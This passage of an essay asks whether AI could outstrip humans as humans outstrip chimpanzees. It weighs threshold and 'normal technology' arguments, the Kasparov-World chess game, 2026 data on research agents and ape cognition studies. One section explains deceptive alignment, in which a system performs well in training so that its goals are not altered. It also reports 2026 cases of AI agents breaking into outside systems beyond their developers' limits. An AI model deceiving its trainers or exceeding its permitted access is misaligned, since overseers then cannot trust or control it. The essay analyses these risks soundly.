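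Better thinking is harder to include in a total. If it only makes each thought more useful, it is one more multiplier. But some ideas may require a mind above a certain level. A single abler mind would then find ideas that no number of weaker minds could, and adding up their thinking would give the wrong answer.

Yudkowsky also objects that small inefficiencies can matter enormously, as they do in a nuclear reactor. In the first reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. If that average had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died away. Suppose each idea similarly prompts an average of *k* further ideas. One idea then leads to a total of 1/(1 − *k*), counting itself. That total is 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 100 when *k* is 0.99, but it has no limit once *k* reaches 1. In this model the last small improvement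 matters more than all the earlier ones, the reverse of the pooling model. Both models are simple and neither is obviously wrong, so choosing between them requires historical evidence.

Yudkowsky uses the printing press as a historical example. He asks why, if speech and writing had already taken people over the threshold, the press seemed to bring civilization greater returns than either. The press changed nobody's brain and only made an existing way of sharing knowledge cheaper. A defender of the threshold can reasonably answer that the returns took centuries and that science and trade contributed. Even so, people greatly increased their power long after they could accumulate knowledge.

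Yudkowsky is willing to believe that humans crossed real thresholds. But he doubts that such a young species is already 99 percent of the way over one, rather than 10 percent or 0.03 percent, and he is extremely sceptical that every large threshold lies in the past. In a sense all gains happen only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, yet new ones have kept arriving. He lists possible future thresholds, including the ability to expand onto new hardware, to rewrite one's own source code and to carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. He admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute claims about one-time gains. This also applies to his own expectation, because a long run of past gains does not guarantee another.

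### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, makes a stronger claim than Vinding. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) argues that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of basic operations can imitate any other. He concludes that human brains can think anything an AI can, limited only by speed and memory, which he expects technology to equalize. On this view, no being could surpass humans the way humans surpass insects.

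The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached a similar view in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008). Finite automata, which are very simple machines, cannot do everything a Turing machine can, but no class of machine exceeds Turing machines by as much. Once a machine passes a certain level, it can simulate any other, though perhaps slowly. Aaronson concluded that people could follow a superhuman history if they played it "in extreme slow motion".

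Speed of thought matters greatly to power. Aaronson's example is a human who thinks ten thousand times faster than normal. An ordinary person would need about 27 years to work through one day of that person's thinking, and would never catch up in a war or a market, even if both could understand exactly the same ideas. Memory matters too. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, notes that treating a human as equivalent to a universal computer assumes the human has unlimited resources, like the endless tape of a Turing machine.

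Carrying out a computation also differs from understanding it. In Yudkowsky's example, an immortal person who never got bored but could not understand linear algebra could in principle use pencil and paper to simulate a computer that was simulating John von Neumann. The person would still not understand linear algebra, even though the simulated von Neumann did. An immortal mouse would also be universal in this sense, so if universality were enough to explain human power, mice should have that power too.

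Deutsch reserves the word "thinking" for processes that create explanations, so merely following rules does not count. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he considers the astronomer Martin Rees's view that some truths may be as far beyond people as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that if an idea required a special piece of brain, an artificial device could send the same signals and people could add it to their brains. He also guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody rewired its neurons in enough detail.

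Patel objects that between 21 and 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level on an adult literacy survey, and so could not reliably find the expiry date on a driving licence. It is hard to believe that all of them could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch attributes the difference to culture and motivation, and points out that his own relatives quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak once they had to migrate. This may be true of many people in the survey, but if every failure to understand something is put down to lack of interest or the wrong upbringing, no observation could show that a person had reached a limit.

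Deutsch's account of prehistory raises a different problem for the one-time argument. He thinks that human ancestors could create explanations hundreds of thousands of years ago. In his view, this soon made them the top predators, but then almost nothing improved for thousands of generations because their cultures suppressed new ideas. If so, most of the growth in human power came long after the threshold, among people whose minds had no new basic ability. Power could then grow further in the same way, even if there is no higher kind of universality.

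### A proof that experts could follow

Mathematics now provides a partial test of whether people can understand what machines discover. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about quantum computers, which can sometimes answer a question about a long string of 0s and 1s after reading far fewer digits than an ordinary computer needs. Most known dramatic savings depend on a hidden pattern in the string. The conjecture implies that the saving cannot be exponential for yes-or-no questions about random strings, which almost never have such a pattern.

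PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the idea with an example in which a quantum computer answers yes with probability 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃, where each *x* is a bit of the input string. A bit's influence is the squared change in this probability when the bit is flipped, averaged over all strings. It is 0.25 for the fourth bit and at most 0.02 for the others. The conjecture is that whenever the answer varies enough, some bit has substantial influence, however long the string. An ordinary computer can therefore keep reading the most influential bit until little doubt remains about the answer.

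A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI), running a non-public Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run in 2026. Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, verified it. Four theorists, Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, then worked through the proof and released an exposition for other experts within days of the announcement. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, thinks humans would very likely have found a proof given some more years.

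This is good evidence that people can understand ideas they failed to find first, and it counts against the claim that humans cannot understand what they cannot discover. But the four readers were unusually well prepared, having proved a special case in August 2026, and the machine's proof built on earlier human work. Aaronson had not yet understood the proof and no longer considered himself an expert on his own conjecture. At that point, only a handful of specialists could understand it.

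Other proofs have been much harder to read. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes OpenAI's release of 372 results on 6 October 2026, when it appeared that humans had yet to understand almost all of the proofs. One result settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the AI's proof impossible to read without help from AI. She complained of unclear steps, irrelevant citations and a strange new construction at the centre of the argument. One evening is far too short to show that a proof is beyond people, and bad writing is not evidence of superhuman thought.

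Mathematics is also the subject in which Deutsch is most likely to be right. A proof that Lean accepts consists of small steps that a patient person could check one by one. People also posed these problems, so the results had to be stated in concepts that people already had. An AI could have a concept that no human can grasp, and it might never appear in answers to human questions. Even complete understanding would not restore the advantage of getting there first, as when a government fully understands a rival's new weapon only a month after an attack.

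### New thresholds or diminishing gains

If the human step was unrepeatable, gains above the human level might shrink steadily. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, describes an AI that improves itself without end, but by half as much each time. Starting from 1, it gains 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and never gets past 2. Yampolskiy replies that shrinking gains can still add up without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does. That series takes 12,367 terms to pass 10, though, so growth that slow would hardly be an explosion. Walsh also points out that exponential growth on one scale is a straight line on another. To tell whether gains are shrinking, researchers need a fixed measure, such as how long a team of people would need to reach the same result.

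Some tasks have a limit that no intelligence can exceed. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, reports that OpenAI's AI found how quickly computers can multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices, and proved that no method can do better. Doubling the width of the tables multiplies the work by about 4.8 at best, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools. But in the same weeks, AI also proved the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP, a famous problem about how hard algebraic calculations are, so progress in mathematics has plainly not levelled off just above the best humans. In 2008 Aaronson had guessed that human-level AI was many centuries or even millennia away, but by September 2026, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, he wrote that "the wild prophecies have come true".

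Rapid progress alone does not show that machines have crossed a new threshold, because faster and more numerous minds of the human kind would also produce it. Clearer evidence would be a result that specialists could not follow after years of study with AI tutors, or a kind of problem that machines solved but on which people made no progress, however many tried. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture is evidence against a new threshold, if Aaronson is right that people were likely to find one. The new limit on matrix multiplication is a harder case, because he had never expected proving one to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the central open problem of his field. If graduate students can learn that proof within a few years, it will support Vinding and Deutsch's view of human understanding, even though a machine found it first.

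## The case that humans with AI tools are not in the chimpanzee's position

Even if an AI could find ideas that no person ever would, people could draw on courts, armies, power stations and other AI systems as well as their own brains. Chimpanzees had nothing comparable when the human line became more capable. They had no institutions through which to act together and no warning, because the change took millions of years. Nor could they use human abilities for their own purposes, whereas anyone with an internet connection can ask one AI system to look for mistakes in the work of another. When Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees deciding whether to build humans, he gives them a choice but none of these resources.

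### Capability and power

The best-known version of this objection is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They place AI alongside electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained things that people used. They reject both utopian and dystopian forecasts of AI because both tend to treat it as "akin to a separate species", as the chimpanzee-human argument does.

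Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a system's *capability*, what it can do, from its *power*, how far it can change its surroundings. People today have much the same brains as people before agriculture, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore count technology as part of human ability and treat AI as the latest addition to it. Chollet also placed most of human intelligence outside the brain, but he was arguing about how fast AI could improve, while Narayanan and Kapoor are more concerned with control. An AI that could run a bank well has no power over anyone's money until a bank gives it access to the accounts, so people can limit what a system controls without limiting its capability.

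*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* restates the normal-technology thesis as a claim about the long chain of causes between a gain in capability and any effect on society. The legal journal Jotwell describes three stages in that chain: invention, such as a new language model; innovation, such as a legal research tool built on that model; and diffusion, when law firms widely adopt the tool. Each stage takes time and gives people a chance to refuse. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange whole buildings around them. In slides for a talk, Narayanan points out that an AI can pass the bar exam without being much use to a law firm, because legal work differs from answering exam questions.

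The strength of this argument varies with the setting. A hospital or a court adopts new technology slowly because mistakes can do serious harm and the law requires caution. An AI company can put a new agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, to work on its own code the day it finishes training. The argument about tools also applies to machines. If humans owe their power to technology and cooperation, then AI systems that write software, operate equipment and work in teams could gain power in the same way. Unlike people, they cannot legally own a factory or sign a contract, but this protects humans only while the factories' owners keep making the decisions.

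### Planning far ahead

Boaz Barak, who criticized Chollet's essay in 2017, later wrote *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* with Ben Edelman. They deny that an AI would defeat humanity by playing "3-dimensional chess", meaning a strategy too deep for people to see. They expect AI to have its greatest advantage on short-horizon tasks, such as writing a program or analysing data, where it gets quick feedback. People can use AI systems for those tasks themselves. To beat people who have these tools, an AI would need to be much better at long-term strategy, and Barak and Edelman think extra intelligence helps less there because the distant future is so hard to predict.

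Chaotic systems such as the weather illustrate why. Suppose that the error in a forecast doubles every month, and that the forecast becomes useless when the error reaches 100 percent. The useful range is then

range in months = log₂(100% / starting error)

A forecaster who starts with an error of 1 percent can predict 6.6 months ahead. A rival whose information is a hundred times as accurate starts with an error of 0.01 percent and can predict 13.3 months ahead, only twice as far.

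However, a good strategist does not need to forecast everything. A company that grows by 10 percent a year will, after 30 years, be about four times as large as a company that started at the same size and grows by 5 percent, even if its managers never look more than a year ahead. The managers only have to make slightly better decisions each year and correct their mistakes. Barak and Edelman can answer that a human-run company with the same AI tools would make equally good short-term decisions. This is reasonable, but their conclusion then depends on people having tools as good as their rival's and being willing to act on the tools' advice. Barak and Edelman say they consider their claims more likely true than false, but not proven.

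### Filling the gaps

Ngo, who set out the second species argument, also gives a reason to expect AI's effects to build up gradually. When an AI lacks some of the abilities a job requires, people can supply them. Early humans had no older species to make up for the abilities they lacked, so a missing ability could hold back everything that depended on it.

Suppose that a project has ten steps, each of which takes a person an hour, and that a machine does any step it has mastered in almost no time. By itself, a machine that has mastered nine steps finishes nothing. When it masters the tenth, its output jumps from zero to its full rate. If people do the missing steps, output rises earlier:

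| Steps the machine can do | Projects finished per ten hours of human work |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 |
| 9 | 10 |
| 10 | no limit from human time |

Output grows smoothly at first, then abruptly. The first five steps together double it, the ninth doubles it alone, and the tenth removes the human limit altogether. Society would have had time to adapt before the last steps, which matters a great deal, but the largest change would still come at the end.

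By that stage, people would also slow the team down. If the machine takes one minute per step, a team that leaves one step to a person needs 69 minutes for a project, while an all-machine team needs 10. A company or an army that keeps a person in the process might then lose to a rival that does not. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the opposite pressure to be stronger in most industries, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business and regulators can require human control. This seems right while the machine still makes many errors. As it becomes more reliable, companies have less commercial reason to keep a person involved, and only a rule would make them do so.

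### Kasparov versus the World

A 1999 chess game is an unusually well-documented contest between one exceptional mind and a large, organized group. Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated player, played White against anyone who wanted to join the other side over the internet. According to *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999), the two sides took turns, making one move a day, and the World Team voted on each of its moves after four players aged 14 to 19 had each recommended one. Microsoft, which organized the match, predicted in *World Chess Champion Garry Kasparov Makes First Move Against World Team* (1999) that the team's "collective power" would make it quite a match for Kasparov.

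Kasparov won after four months and 62 moves. According to Microsoft, more than 50,000 people had voted. US Chess' *Kasparov vs. the World* reports that the game was so close and inventive that some called it the greatest correspondence game ever played. The crowd therefore played far better than its average member could have, but it still lost to one person.

Adding up votes cannot explain how well the World Team did against Kasparov, because voting magnifies the typical player's tendency to choose well or badly. Suppose there are two plausible moves and each of 1,001 people independently has a 55 percent chance of preferring the better one. The majority will then be right about 99.9 percent of the time. But if the position is deceptive and each person has only a 45 percent chance, the majority will be wrong about 99.9 percent of the time. Kasparov was very good at creating deceptive positions.

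The World Team did better because good analysis spread. Richard Bean wrote on the technology site Slashdot that one of the four coaches, the 15-year-old Irina Krush, put in far more effort than the other three. She found a strong new idea at move 10. The chess master Ken Regan, who helped her analyze the game, recalls in *Garry Kasparov vs. the Rest of the World* that she checked the idea with another coach before learning that the organizers discouraged such contact. Voters could follow her explanation of the idea even though they could never have found it themselves. Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, compares the game with an earlier one in which another champion, Anatoly Karpov, crushed a World Team. He attributes much of the difference to a better system for coordinating the team, which arose partly by design and partly by luck. Kasparov could also read the team's discussions of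 its plans and see the reasoning behind its moves.

Kasparov's game against the World Team gives some support to each side of the dispute about AI. People who combine their knowledge well can come close to matching a much better mind, especially if good ideas are easier to recognize than to find. But the team's best contributors were already strong players, so the gap between them and Kasparov was small compared with the gap between a chimpanzee and a person. Both sides also had a day for each move, whereas an AI might think thousands of times faster than its human opponents. Kasparov could not take extra turns, copy himself or cut the team's internet connection. Losing also had no consequences for the World Team, but losing control of a country's infrastructure would.

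### People and agents at work in 2026

AI companies are now the best place to observe how people and capable machines divide work, because their staff use the newest agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent.

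The success rate on the shorter tasks doubled in seven months, but the share that agents did not complete by themselves fell only from 77 to 54 percent. Some of that change may also have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Performance also varied by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. A person who knows which tasks to delegate can therefore get much more from such a system than its average success rate suggests, which is roughly what the gap-filling argument predicts.

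The remaining gaps seem to be mostly in planning and judgement. High-level planning was only a small part of what OpenAI's agents did, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in an earlier six-month period needed at least one human intervention. In interviews, OpenAI's researchers criticized the agents' research judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex, the company's coding agent, helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reports that one researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

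Google DeepMind was more cautious in October, when Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole. AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. But in an interview published on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

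Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Even if the estimate is too high, the change took six months, while factories took decades to adopt electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow diffusion may hold for most of the economy but not for the companies that build AI, where the speed of adoption matters most to how soon the next systems arrive.

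A participant in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI's agents do much more demanding work than most personal assistants would, but they fail at about half of it, and their users are experts in AI. The agents are close enough to meeting his test that the disagreement should soon be about evidence instead of predictions.

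### When the tool is itself an agent

Most of these arguments group people with their tools against a dangerous AI, but the tools may be copies of that AI. A government that relied on an AI to check another AI's work would gain little if both had the same undesirable goals.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* explains how this could happen even to tools trained only on short tasks. Suppose a system acquires a long-term goal during training. Many such goals would be better served if the finished system still had them, which gives the system a reason to perform well on every training task so that training does not alter its goals. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*. The system would look just like a helpful tool with no long-term aims. Barak and Edelman assume that people will have capable short-term tools with no plans of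 their own, but on the commenter's account, good results on short tasks would not be enough to show that a tool was of this kind.

The argument shows that deceptive alignment is possible but does not establish how likely it is. Less dramatic failures have already occurred. *OpenAI同日发布两份文件* (吕, 2026) describes two cases from 2026. In one, an OpenAI model broke into systems connected with Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. In the other, an agent intruded on a German programmers' website. Both systems went beyond the limits their developers had intended. Explaining these cases does not require a hidden long-term goal, since a system may break a rule because doing so helps it finish its task. But they still weaken the view that AI is a tool that stays within the limits people set.

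The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that benchmarks can mislead and that institutions adopt technology slowly, but argues that Narayanan and Kapoor still understate AI's impact. They explicitly reject the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future. Their view suited a chatbot that answered one question at a time, but it fits less well when more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers regularly have at least four agents running at once, and the agents do the equivalent of 5.7 working days for each researcher every day. People still set the agents' tasks, so the agents are doing delegated work rather than forming a rival society, but they already have the numbers and the access to technology that such a society would need.

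### Whether the tools keep pace

The disagreement is therefore about whether the tools people can rely on keep pace with the systems they may have to face. Cybersecurity provides an early test, because attackers and defenders both use AI. Since September 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed a marked rise in attacks that use AI agents, which search systems for weaknesses quickly, cheaply and without tiring. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (NCSC, 2026) advises organizations on how to respond. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses was new and that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

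This is good evidence that existing human institutions can cope with more capable attackers. But the attacks increased because many organizations had not taken the available precautions. Laws, weapons and software protect people only if somebody uses them in time. The finding also covers only attacks that someone noticed. The NCSC said current attack tools are noisy and easy to detect, but warned that future ones might be built for stealth.

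Defenders gain from AI as well. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The volunteers and companies who maintain Linux, the operating system on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month. However, an NCSC specialist expects AI to help attackers more than defenders for now, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on. In December the agency gave a stronger warning in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (NCSC, 2026), saying that progress in the most advanced models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

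Keeping pace could become harder if AI progress speeds up. Suppose that the longest task an AI can complete doubles every six months, and that people need a year to test a system before they trust it with their defences. The newest systems can then complete tasks four times as long as the trusted ones can. If the doubling time falls to three months, they can complete tasks 16 times as long. To keep the gap at four, people would have to finish testing in six months. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their historical rate on clearly defined tasks, so progress may already have sped up by roughly this much at one company.

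吕 reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory could align and monitor its systems reliably enough to keep developing them responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hoped that companies would slow down voluntarily until they had agreed on common safety standards. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published this warning alongside its evidence that AI was speeding up its research. People can delay AI development while they prepare for it, as chimpanzees never could with human evolution, but only if the competing companies and governments agree.

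People's AI tools do not have to match a rival system at everything. A repaired security flaw stays repaired however clever the next attacker is, and a weak program can check every step of a proof that it could never have found. But many decisions cannot be checked this way. If an AI recommends a ten-year plan for a country's power grid, a less capable assistant may be unable to tell whether the plan is excellent or secretly serves some other purpose, and the results may come too late to inform the decision.

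## What tests show about individual chimpanzees and humans

All of these positions depend on an estimate of how much more capable one human is than one chimpanzee. Yudkowsky attributes much of human power to the individual brain, while Boyd and colleagues attribute more of it to what people learn from one another. Psychologists have tried to measure the difference in individual ability by giving both species the same problems. They cannot exclude the help of culture from the comparison, because every human they can test has grown up with it.

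### Apes and toddlers

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans in Indonesia and 105 German children. The children were two and a half years old, so they could talk but had not started school. The chimpanzees were 10 years old on average. Each participant worked alone with a human experimenter for three to five hours over several days.

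The battery was meant to decide between two explanations of human cognition. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have outscored the apes by about the same amount on every task. The *cultural intelligence hypothesis* instead predicts that children of this age are ahead mainly in the skills they need to learn from others.

| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
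|---|---|---|---|
| Space (such as tracking a hidden reward) | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality (including tool use) | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Social learning (copying a solution) | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication (such as pointing) | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind (following a gaze, reading intentions) | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |

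The pattern fits the cultural prediction well, but less neatly than the averages suggest. Chimpanzees and children tied on causality only because of one task, in which participants had a single chance to pull in a reward with a stick. Chimpanzees succeeded 74 percent of the time and children 23 percent. On the other three causality tasks, such as working out where a reward was from the noise it made, children averaged 80 percent and chimpanzees 63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may therefore be distinctive in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

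Guessing also narrows the gap in scores on physical tasks. On a task with two options, someone who knows the answer a fraction *k* of the time and otherwise guesses will score *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 on average. A score of 85 percent therefore corresponds to knowing the answer 70 percent of the time, and a score of 61 percent to knowing it 22 percent of the time. Participants could score by guessing on 90 percent of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones.

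The social gap also comes partly from averaging. The task of copying a solution had three trials but counts for a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead shrinks from 38 points to 20, which is still large.

Results from other species raise more serious doubts about what the battery measures. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and found that they performed largely on par with apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens also did about as well as apes. *The lemur baseline* reports that lemurs matched apes on the social tasks, and that two of the three lemur species beat them on theory of mind, although a chimpanzee's brain is more than 200 times the size of a mouse lemur's. These results suggest that the battery is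 too coarse to detect much of what a larger brain does. Brain size could instead matter very little, but that seems less likely because apes did lead on the spatial tasks. A tie between chimpanzees and toddlers on this battery is therefore weak evidence that their minds are equally powerful.

### Ayumu's memory

On one test, a chimpanzee beat human adults. In *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*, Inoue and Matsuzawa taught three mothers and their young to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In the main test, five numerals appeared in random places for a fraction of a second before white squares covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Guessing would succeed once in 120 attempts on average.

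Nine university students got about 80 percent right when the numerals stayed on the screen for 650 milliseconds but only about 40 percent at 210 milliseconds, according to Science News Explores' *Primate memory showdown*. The shorter duration leaves too little time to move one's eyes around the screen. Ayumu, a young male chimpanzee, scored nearly 80 percent at both durations. His mother Ai, who had used numerals for far longer, did worse than the average student.

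Ayumu had practised much more than the students. Each chimpanzee completed 500 test trials after years of training, while each student completed 50. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) gave two people practice, and both reached Ayumu's level on five numerals.

Ayumu seems to have more of an advantage over people when the lists are longer. For *The Chimp Challenge*, Roberts and Quillinan put a version of the game online, and about 170 people played it. Among the better players, 66 came within five points of Ayumu's score on five numerals, though many had played few rounds, and the game was easier because the numerals always ran in an unbroken sequence from 1. When nine numerals were shown for 210 milliseconds, people succeeded in only 75 of 2,347 attempts, and the best player got 18 percent right. Roberts and Quillinan cite reports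 of chimpanzees getting 80 percent right with eight numerals. In *Are Humans Smarter Than Chimps?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal credits Ayumu with 80 percent on nine, but that figure seems to come from a version in which the numerals stayed visible until he touched the first one.

Matsuzawa suggests that humans lost some of this visual memory as their brains made room for language. One version of this idea is that the meanings people attach to numerals interfere with their memory. But when Roberts and Quillinan replaced the numerals with unfamiliar symbols, people did worse. They may have found the new symbols harder to tell apart, so this result is only mild evidence against his suggestion.

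Taking in a screen at a glance is also only part of *working memory*, which includes holding information in mind while using it. Read, Manrique and Walker (2022) reviewed many experiments in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* and concluded that chimpanzees can hold about two items, give or take one, while human adults can hold about seven, give or take two. They put chimpanzees at the level of children aged four or five. A search task that needed little training gave a somewhat higher estimate. Christoph Völter, who led that study, says in Seed Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory* that the chimpanzees performed like seven-year-olds. But unlike people, they did not use search strategies to reduce how much they had to remember, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Chimpanzees' working memory similar to ours*.

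A chimpanzee's memory may resemble that of a four-year-old, a seven-year-old or an unusually gifted adult, depending on the task. Ayumu's scores show that humans are not better at everything, but we can learn little from them about the kinds of thinking needed to make a tool or plan a hunt.

### A game of matching and mismatching

In *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (2014), Martin, Bhui and colleagues had pairs of players choose left or right on touchscreens at the same time. One player, the Matcher, won if the choices were the same, and the other, the Mismatcher, won if they differed. The chimpanzees played for food in mother-and-child pairs.

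Game theory predicts how often each player should choose each side if neither can gain by changing. Suppose a match on the left pays the Matcher three pieces of food and a match on the right pays one. The Mismatcher should then go right 75 percent of the time. The Matcher would average 0.75 pieces a round from going left (0.25 × 3) and the same from going right (0.75 × 1), and so would have no reason to prefer either. If the Mismatcher instead chose both sides equally often, the Matcher would do best by always going left, averaging 1.5 pieces a round, but the Mismatcher could then win every round by going right. Oddly, a change in the Matcher's rewards should change only the Mismatcher's behaviour.

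The chimpanzees came very close to these predictions. Across three versions of the game, Mismatchers went right 50, 73 and 79 percent of the time, against predicted rates of 50, 75 and 80 percent. In the one version that humans also played, the chimpanzees were off by 2 percentage points on average, while people in Japan and in Bossou, Guinea, were off by about 13. The chimpanzees played many more rounds, but they were still closer to the predictions when Martin and colleagues counted only the first 400, the number the humans had played.

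A player can come close to the predicted strategy by tracking the opponent's recent choices, without thinking about what the opponent is thinking. The chimpanzees responded to these choices more strongly than the people did, though that analysis left out a quarter of the chimpanzee sessions, in which an animal had kept pressing one side. The predicted strategy is not always the most profitable, because a player who noticed an opponent's bad habit would win more by exploiting it.

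Martin and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees are well practised at this kind of contest because they compete for rank throughout their lives. They also point out that the experiment prevented people from talking. Talking could not have raised the players' total winnings in this game, but it can increase the total gains from most of the activities that made humans powerful.

### Learning from a demonstration

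The largest gap in the toddler study was in copying a solution, and puzzle boxes test this ability more thoroughly. In 2012 Lewis Dean and colleagues published an experiment using a box with three stages that had to be solved in order, each for a better reward. Groups of chimpanzees had the box for 30 hours, and only one of 33 animals reached the final stage. Groups of three- and four-year-old children had it for two and a half hours, and in five of the eight groups at least two children reached the final stage. The children instructed and copied each other and shared rewards, and those who received more of this help got further.

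In a study published in 2024, Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees learn from others only what they could have found out alone, as the failure described above might suggest. The study took place at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from the researchers' box, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull a drawer open and hold it, put the ball inside and push the drawer shut. None of 66 chimpanzees worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one animal in each of two groups, and over the next three months 14 others learned the skill.

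Chimpanzees can therefore learn from others a skill that a large group of them failed to invent, so the difference from humans is one of degree, though it may still be large. Fourteen chimpanzees learned the skill in three months, which is slow compared with the children in Dean's study, but the two studies used different boxes and no people were tested on the Zambian one. The Zambian experiment also did not test whether chimpanzees could improve on the skill, which cumulative culture requires.

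The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who helped design the toddler study, recalls concluding from several studies that chimpanzees *emulate*, meaning that they reproduce a result in their own way, while children *imitate* the actions themselves. He adds that later work, some of it by his own team, required him to soften this view (Tomasello, 2018).

### Weighing evidence and judging what others know

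Researchers have also revised their estimates of how well apes reason. In 2025 Hanna Schleihauf and colleagues reported in *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* that chimpanzees consider how strong their evidence is. Each chimpanzee got a clue that food was in one container, chose that container, and then got a clue that the food was in another. The chimpanzees tended to switch when the second clue was stronger than the first and to keep their original choice when the second clue was weaker.

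This is the correct response under probability theory. If the first clue makes container A twice as likely as B, and the second makes B nine times as likely as A, the odds favour B by 9 to 2. If the stronger clue comes first, the odds favour the original choice by 9 to 2. An animal that always followed the latest clue would switch in both cases, while one that kept its first choice out of habit would never switch.

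In *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes*, Tomasello (2022) reviews 25 years of research and concludes that great apes understand others' goals, intentions, perceptions and knowledge, and use this understanding when they compete. In a study published in 2025, Luke Townrow and Christopher Krupenye had three bonobos watch someone hide a treat under one of three cups, which a human partner then had to find for them. The bonobos pointed to the right cup more often, and sooner, when the partner had not seen where the treat went. Three animals that live closely with people cannot represent the whole species, but they show that an ape brain can keep track of what someone else doesn't know and act on it.

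These results make it less likely that a single ability missing in apes explains human power, because researchers keep finding the most obvious candidates in apes to some degree. The results don't show that apes have these abilities to anything like the human degree. A chimpanzee weighing two clues about a piece of food is doing something much simpler than a doctor weighing twenty clues about a disease.

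### Relations between relations

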